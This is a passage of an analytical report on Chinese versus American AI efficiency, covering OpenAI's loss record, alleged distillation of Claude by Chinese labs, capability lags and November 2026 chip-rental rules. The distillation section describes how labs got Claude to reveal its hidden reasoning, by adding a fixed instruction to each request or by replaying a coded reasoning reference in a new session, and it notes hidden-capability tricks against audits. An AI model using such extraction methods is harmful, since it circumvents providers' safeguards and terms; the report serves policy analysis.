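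Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several labs released reasoning models within months of o1. But even a lab that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival continued to improve. Epoch AI guesses that labs with less compute can narrow a tenfold gap severalfold, mainly by training on the outputs of stronger models, but probably can't close it. That is compatible with a same-date multiplier of two to four, but better research would then explain little of the multiplier.

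### What OpenAI's loss record adds

The published rates of progress come from models whose compute and performance outsiders can estimate, so they could miss methods that a closed lab keeps secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provides rare inside evidence. It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was excluded from training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

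OpenAI also calls this loss log-perplexity. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and a loss of 0.91 means 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%.

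Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to this record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

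Better methods lower loss, but so does more compute, and OpenAI didn't publish the FLOP used for each model, so outsiders can't turn the record into an efficiency multiplier. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a fairly mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and put its unused compute into larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the company's model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

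If gw is right, OpenAI already had much better methods at the end of 2025 than its released models showed. Azhar and Petrovic's estimate uses Chinese compute from that same time. Chinese labs' methods may then have been more efficient than those behind the American models on the market, but no more efficient than the ones American researchers already had. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI could still have made progress in that period, because a lab that reaches the same loss with less compute has become more efficient.

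Part of that level stretch may come from the measurement. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the record may not correct for this. When a model uses fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text equally well. The sample of code is also small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that such problems explain the shape of the curve but doesn't rule it out.

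The models' capabilities also show less sign of a break. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's nor METR's capability index shows a break at the same time. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason through a problem, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays about the same. Consistent with this, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning.

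Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll. OpenAI's jump may therefore be partly a recovery from its own earlier trouble. The sevenfold acceleration should not be applied to every American lab, but the record shows that a large change can happen inside one lab without outsiders being able to measure it.

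### What a fair comparison would require

OpenAI and Anthropic measured their losses on different data, so even these two American curves aren't comparable. Comparing the efficiency of two countries is harder still, and would require models that finished training at about the same time and a common measure of how good they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every lab's models. The loss should then be measured per character of text, so that different ways of splitting the text into tokens don't affect the result. Because loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the comparison would also need tests of finished models on tasks that the labs had not prepared for.

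Labs could manipulate the results. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss, since it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. A government could use subtler versions of this trick to conceal its labs' progress. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developers had hidden.

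The compute figures would have to cover pretraining, reinforcement learning, the generation of training data, and some share of the compute used for any other model whose outputs went into training. If efficiency gains grow with scale, one total per model wouldn't be enough. The auditors would need each lab's scaling curve, from runs of several sizes with the same methods, to find the efficiency multiplier at any given amount of compute.

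The cleanest test would be for an independent team to train one series of models with a Chinese lab's methods and another with an American lab's, using the same chips and the same amounts of compute. The team should run the test once with the same training text for both series, to isolate the design of the model and its training. It should then repeat the test with each lab's own data, because choosing and cleaning data is part of a lab's skill. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that better data has improved compute efficiency by up to a factor of three, but they consider these estimates highly uncertain.

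DeepSeek and Moonshot have published enough for researchers to attempt much of the Chinese half, although neither has released its training data. The American half would require OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to share methods they guard closely. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since a pretraining run the size of Kimi K3's would cost roughly $17 million to $35 million at V3's speed and a rental price of $2 a chip-hour.

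## How far Chinese models depend on American ones

American labs may have unintentionally supplied some of the compute behind Chinese models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model, the student, to imitate the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. Outsiders who count only the student's FLOP will mistake the teacher's contribution for better methods. If distillation explains much of the two- to fourfold efficiency multiplier, the Chinese advantage depends on access to American models.

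### What the student saves

Suppose a model can solve a hard programming task once in 200 attempts, each 10,000 tokens long. In reinforcement learning, it has to generate about 200 attempts to find one success to learn from. At two FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, a model with N active parameters needs:

searching for a solution: 200 × 10,000 × 2N + 10,000 × 6N ≈ 4.1 × 10^6 × N FLOP

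learning from the teacher's solution: 10,000 × 6N = 6 × 10^4 × N FLOP

The student model gets the same worked solution with nearly 70 times less compute, because the teacher model's developer has already used compute to find it. The saving over a whole training run is much smaller. On a task the student already solves half the time, the saving is less than a factor of two. The student also needs its own pretraining before it can learn much from the teacher's reasoning.

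A teacher model can help in other ways too. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes DeepSeek using Anthropic's Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Z.ai used Claude to filter training data, and Alibaba used it for research on model architecture. This help saves researchers' time as well as compute.

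Copying a model's weights is different from distilling it. Anyone who has the weights can run the finished model without any training. Distillation trains a separate "student" model, which has its own parameters and often a different design, and which learns only from the original model's answers.

Distillation works the same way whether or not the teacher model's owner allows it. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models covertly, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. After the release of Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, similarly called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and large-scale covert distillation unacceptable, according to Axios'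 *White House draws new AI line on China*. The law is less clear, because whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets is a new question. Just Security also discusses the charge that American labs are being hypocritical, since they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet.

### The September advisory and Anthropic's count

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out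 the cost of data obtained through distillation.

The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month. They come to about 190 million exchanges with Claude, nearly 12 times the 16 million it had reported in February:

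| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The labs mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows only in summary. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a coded reference to the hidden reasoning that came with Claude's replies. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

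Not all of the 190 million exchanges became training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the company's own service may have been partly testing Claude. Testers can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

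Outsiders can't check these counts, because only the American companies and their cloud partners see the requests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors. But some details are hard to explain innocently. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Large-scale distillation very likely took place, though how much it contributed to the finished models is much less certain.

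### The Chinese replies

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, as did an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, who called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce had already responded in July to American threats of sanctions over K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said there was no actual evidence and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

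The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. This is weak evidence of independence because, although pretraining takes months, a lab can train on a teacher model's answers during post-training, shortly before release.

In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, defended distillation as a common industry technique. Defending the technique is not the same as denying that Chinese labs distilled Claude. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's exchanges with Claude.

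Moonshot credits K3's 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2 to its architecture, training methods and data. Claude's answers don't reveal how Anthropic designed Claude, so Moonshot is very unlikely to have got K3's architecture by distillation. The data could still include Claude's answers, but Moonshot gives a single figure for all three, so the data's share of the gain is unclear.

### Models listed before they existed

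Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models:

| American model in the advisory | Release | Early enough for the original V3 or R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
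| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 (if GPT-4o mini) or April 2025 (if GPT-4.1 mini) | Possibly |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At least nine of the 12 models were released too late. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also fall outside the period the agencies gave. The agencies may be including later versions in "V3", since DeepSeek updated the model in March 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. That reading doesn't work for R1, because its last update, in May 2025, came before Grok 4 and the three models released after it.

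The $5.6 million figure applies only to the original V3, and of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini came out early enough to have contributed to it. This weakens the agencies' objection to the figure. DeepSeek may well have used those models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. But paying for that data would not have changed the FLOP in V3's training run or the price of renting the chips. The agencies are right only that $5.6 million leaves out part of what it took to make V3 as capable as it is.

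MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. They may mean a later update of M2. The sources they list for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs was probably allowed.

The most important claim about a recent model is that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. The order of release doesn't rule this out, since *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compared the two models on the day K3 came out. However, Anthropic's account gives the claim little support. Anthropic found that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day sample went to Opus, an older and weaker line of models. Z.ai is the only lab it describes as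 targeting Fable, and Z.ai gave up on extracting Fable's hacking skills because of the safeguards. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish.

### How much capability distillation adds

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. But scale and sophistication show how much the labs wanted the data, not how much it improved their models. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 750 billion tokens, or about 2% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro. That is too little to replace pretraining, though it could replace a lot of the reinforcement learning that follows.

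Many of the savings in pretraining also don't depend on a teacher model. Moonshot halved training compute in its experiments just by changing the optimiser, and SK Telecom could use DeepSeek's compressed attention without access to Claude. The word "core" is therefore too strong if it means that Chinese labs have few efficient methods of their own.

The contribution to post-training is harder to measure. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily tell how much a campaign improves a model, and that the gain probably varies with the skill being copied and the lab's ability to use the data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, and that the gains spread to subjects that barely appeared in the exchanges, including biology and hacking. But it doesn't say how much compute those gains would save.

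Epoch AI's guess that smaller labs can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold, mostly by training on stronger models' outputs, is the closest thing to an independent figure here. If "severalfold" means three, the same-date multiplier of two to four divides as follows:

low end: 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.7

high end: 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3

On that assumption, Chinese labs' own methods would be about as efficient as American ones. If distillation saves only a factor of 1.5, their methods would be 1.3 to 2.7 times as efficient. Both cases are plausible, and the second fits the view of Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, that distillation alone couldn't explain K3.

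Distillation also seems to copy some abilities better than others. In the April 2026 memorandum that accused China of industrial-scale theft, the White House conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios reports that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models. K3 may have learned little from Fable, or Fable's safeguards may have kept hacking skills out of its answers.

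### Catching up and going beyond

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so the teacher must already exist and the lab must be able to query it. The technique therefore helps a lab a great deal in matching existing models, but much less in surpassing them.

Take the earlier example of an agreement that forbids a capability requiring 16 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Country B can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and its own methods have a multiplier of 1. Suppose distillation raises the multiplier to 3, but only up to the level of the best model that Country B can query:

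| Best model available to query (effective compute) | Days to reach its level | Further days to the forbidden level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 133 | 1,200 | 1,333 |
| 16 × 10^26 FLOP | 533 | 0 | 533 |

Distillation cuts the time by two-thirds if a model with the forbidden capability is already on sale, but by only a sixth if the best available model is well below it. Chinese labs have so far been catching up with models on sale, as in the last row. If everyone had obeyed an agreement, nobody would be selling a forbidden model, so a state that broke out would be closer to the middle row. An efficiency multiplier measured while Chinese labs were catching up is therefore probably too high for estimating how long a breakout beyond the permitted level would take.

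A student model can surpass its teacher. The agencies say that Chinese labs try to copy the best abilities of each American model, so a student could combine them and be better overall than any one teacher. It can also continue training with its own reinforcement learning. A teacher that grades answers may help a student solve problems the teacher can't, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The middle row therefore somewhat understates Country B's chances.

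For distillation, the relevant level is that of the models on sale, which may be below the real frontier. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos, its stronger model, which the general public can't use. Keeping a model private therefore protects it from distillation, but if a model is already on sale, withdrawing it doesn't remove the answers that other labs have saved. Resellers also sell stored exchanges, so a lab that never had an account can still buy them.

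When a model's weights are open, no company can cut off access or count requests. Anyone who downloads the weights can read all of the model's reasoning and see the probability it gives to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than the text alone. They can also continue training the model itself instead of training a student, which saves the whole cost of pretraining. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 will be the largest known open-weight model once Moonshot releases its weights. American open models may offer little to the leading Chinese labs, but developers in a third country could start from K3.

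Stolen weights are more dangerous because they could come from a model that was never on sale. If Country A had built a forbidden model before the agreement and kept a copy, a thief would need no training compute, only enough chips to run the model. A model the size of K3 fits on 18 H800s. Country B's breakout time would depend on how well Country A guarded the file, and a ceiling on chips would mainly limit how many copies Country B could run.

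## What the capability gap and the restrictions of November 2026 show

The efficiency multiplier depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Estimates of the lag based on 2026 test results range from about five weeks to about eight months. The longest record comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, ran its own tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

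Later that month Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the usual gap of six to eight months had closed to "a matter of weeks". The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with American models on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and got quite different results.

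| Chinese model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average (4–14) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own statement | 3–6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | about 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
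| Kimi K3 | ECI, as calculated by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 |

All of these look backwards, to when American models reached the level that the Chinese model has now.

### Weeks or months for Kimi K3

Fedasiuk's claim fairly describes one ranking. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Fable 5, which was 37 days old, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

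The ECI includes FrontierMath and gives more weight to difficult tests. From the first available results, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 for K3, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The resulting lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months is only a little shorter than the 6.1 months between the trend lines for the two countries' best models, so K3 seems to have roughly continued the Chinese trend. This finding is preliminary because it relies on a handful of benchmarks and the 90% interval for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2.

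K3 did worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so in about 20. The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months. For an agreement that forbids a particular dangerous capability, the lag in that capability matters more than any overall average.

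The lag also depends on the date of the comparison, because it grows until the next Chinese release. American models had reached K3's level by February or March 2026. Epoch AI reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174, and no score for a Chinese model later than K3 has appeared alongside it. If K3 is still the best Chinese model, the lag was nine or ten months by early December, about twice the lag when K3 came out.

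Release dates also don't show how long American labs have their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Mythos scores about 161 when converted to the ECI. Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027 on Scaling01's trend line, 11 months after the announcement. The forecast's 90% range is roughly 9 to 14 months.

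### Why public benchmarks can make a model look better

A lab that publishes its own results can choose tests on which its model does well. Moonshot reported results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking or long texts.

Public questions can also end up in training data. Even without leaked questions, a lab can use reinforcement learning on very similar tasks, which raises the score more than the general skill. Tests with unpublished questions reduce this problem. CAISI used two such tests on V4-Pro: part of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, and its own PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language.

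| Test | Questions | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 both average 87% on these three public tests, but V4-Pro is 16 or 17 points behind on the other two. Leaked questions may not fully explain this difference, because a stronger model has little room to score higher when scores are near 100%, and V4-Pro was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on a public set of hacking problems.

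CAISI is part of the American government, so it had reason to find a large gap. But it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4-Pro on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. Its choice of subjects still affects the size of the gap. It gave five subjects equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test that V4-Pro took, so one of V4-Pro's weakest results counted for a fifth of the total. DeepSeek said V4-Pro was three to six months behind, a larger gap than the two months implied by DeepSeek's own benchmarks.

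Z.ai made a bolder claim about GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Small details of a test also affect the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

These differences have a large effect on estimates of efficiency. Take an eightfold gap in chips, American compute growing 2.8-fold a year and general progress of threefold a year, as before:

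two-month lag: 8 ÷ 2.8^(2/12) ÷ 3^(2/12) ≈ 5.6

eight-month lag: 8 ÷ 2.8^(8/12) ÷ 3^(8/12) ≈ 1.9

DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks would therefore make Chinese labs look about three times as efficient as CAISI's would. The eight-month figure is better because it is based partly on tests that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for.

### A steady lag in months and a growing lag in compute

On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023. Over roughly the same period, by Azhar and Petrovic's estimate, the American advantage in compute grew from threefold to nearly eightfold. It is tempting to conclude that compute hardly matters, but a lag in months responds only weakly to a lag in compute:

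lag in years = log(compute ratio ÷ efficiency multiplier) ÷ log(yearly growth of the frontier's effective compute)

With the frontier's effective compute growing about twelvefold a year and equally good methods in both countries, the formula gives:

threefold compute ratio: log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.44 years, or 5.3 months

eightfold compute ratio: log 8 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.84 years, or 10 months

So the whole change in the compute ratio should have added less than five months to the lag. An increase that small is hard to detect because the measured lag has varied between four and 14 months. If the lag stayed constant, the Chinese multiplier must have risen about 2.7-fold to compensate, through better methods, distillation or rented chips that the estimate missed.

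Faster progress at the frontier can also keep the lag short when measured in months. If effective compute grew thirtyfold a year, an eightfold ratio would equal a lag of only 7.3 months. The Chinese labs would be no better off, because more progress would happen each month. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Fable 5 scored 160 on the ECI in June and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a gain of 14 points in five months. OpenAI's models had been gaining about 14 points a year on scaling01's trend line. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one.

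### The rule of 19 November

A sudden loss of chips would test efficiency better than these slow trends do, and Washington began to impose something close to one in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, and these rented chips made up the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate of their chip stock. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule meant to stop them from using such rentals to get around the limits on shipping chips to China.

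The rule requires a licence and isn't a ban, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, suppliers of advanced American chips have needed one if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

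12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives the same figure of 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, which is less than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. Kimi K3's pretraining would take them 13 to 27 months. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between connected sites. A lab could still use a few hundred chips at scattered sites for experiments.

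The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they risk losing access to future chips. Chinese labs therefore hadn't necessarily lost much compute by the end of November.

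### What the labs expect

Reuters, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 26 November that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents chips abroad to train its models. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for K3, which weakens K3 as an example of a lab succeeding without them.

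If compute were the only thing holding Moonshot back, doubling the interval would mean losing about half its compute. The six-month schedule already relied on compute-efficiency gains like the 2.5-fold improvement Moonshot says it made in the year between K2 and K3. To stay on schedule with half the chips, Moonshot would need a further twofold gain on top of its normal progress, and its staff evidently don't expect to find one in time.

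The capability gap could widen considerably. K3 was about five months behind when it came out, so by mid-2027 it would be about 16 months behind, longer than any gap Epoch AI has recorded. China's lag would be shorter if DeepSeek, Alibaba or another lab released a better model before then.

Tencent's evidence is firmer because its executives spoke on the record. Martin Lau, its president, told analysts that the next version of the Hunyuan model would take longer to train, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). Lau expected a delay even though he said that compute efficiency was rising quickly every year and that Tencent had trained its current model very efficiently (钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026)). Tencent doesn't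 seem to be short of money, since its capital spending in the third quarter was more than six times that of a year earlier.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, saw no impact on the company's cloud business, which mostly runs existing models (inference) and can manage with a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. The large savings that Chinese labs have made in inference probably help.

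Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said cloud revenue growth could fall to between 30% and 45%, from 53% for AI and cloud together in the latest quarter. Wu said it was too early to know the effect on the company's Qwen models. He added that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, and he expected their production to increase in 2027 or 2028.

### Two causes at once

The new rule can't explain much of the delay so far. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The rule took effect only on the 19th and gave existing services another 90 days. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The source also predicted that the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

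Moonshot faces both problems too. The safeguards against distillation have slowed its work, and it has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy, as Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the change comes from lost chips and how much from the safeguards. It might help a little to compare Moonshot, which depends on renting chips, with Z.ai, which has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips. If both slow down equally, the safeguards are the more likely cause, but if Moonshot slows much more, the loss of rented chips is more likely.

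Insiders may also blame Washington for ordinary engineering trouble, which is common in training runs of this size. The reports are still good evidence that several labs expect to need more time when they lose chips, and therefore don't think efficiency can replace chips at short notice. The reports don't show how long the delays will last or how much capability the labs will lose.

The labs have already begun to adapt. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia hardware and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending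 to Chinese alternatives* (2026). If the gap widens in 2027 and narrows again once Chinese chips become plentiful, China will have replaced foreign chips with domestic ones, which would be little evidence about efficiency.

### GLM-5.4 as a counter-example

On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, Z.ai got the performance of a model about three or four times as large while its own larger model was stuck.

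The claim needs outside testing, especially as Z.ai's description of GLM-5.2 was more favorable than CAISI's results. Parameters are also a poor measure of compute. A looped transformer, for example, runs each token through the same layers several times, so it needs less memory than a larger model but may need just as much arithmetic. GLM-5.4 would be evidence that efficiency can replace chips only if it matched the larger models on unpublished tests and used fewer training FLOP, including those used to train its base model. Z.ai still plans to finish GLM-5.5, so it presumably expects the larger model to do things that the new design can't.

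## Reinforcement learning and inference under a cap on training

Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on a base model it already had. Other labs have made large gains the same way, which is a problem for any training cap that counts only pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Post-training then became the main source of progress. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

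Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model. A cap set between the two amounts would have allowed GPT-5 but not GPT-4.5. The drop may have been temporary, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure for R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained before R1. Each training step went roughly as follows:

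1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all.
2. A program scored every answer, with one reward for a correct result and another for following the required format.
3. The software compared each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same question.
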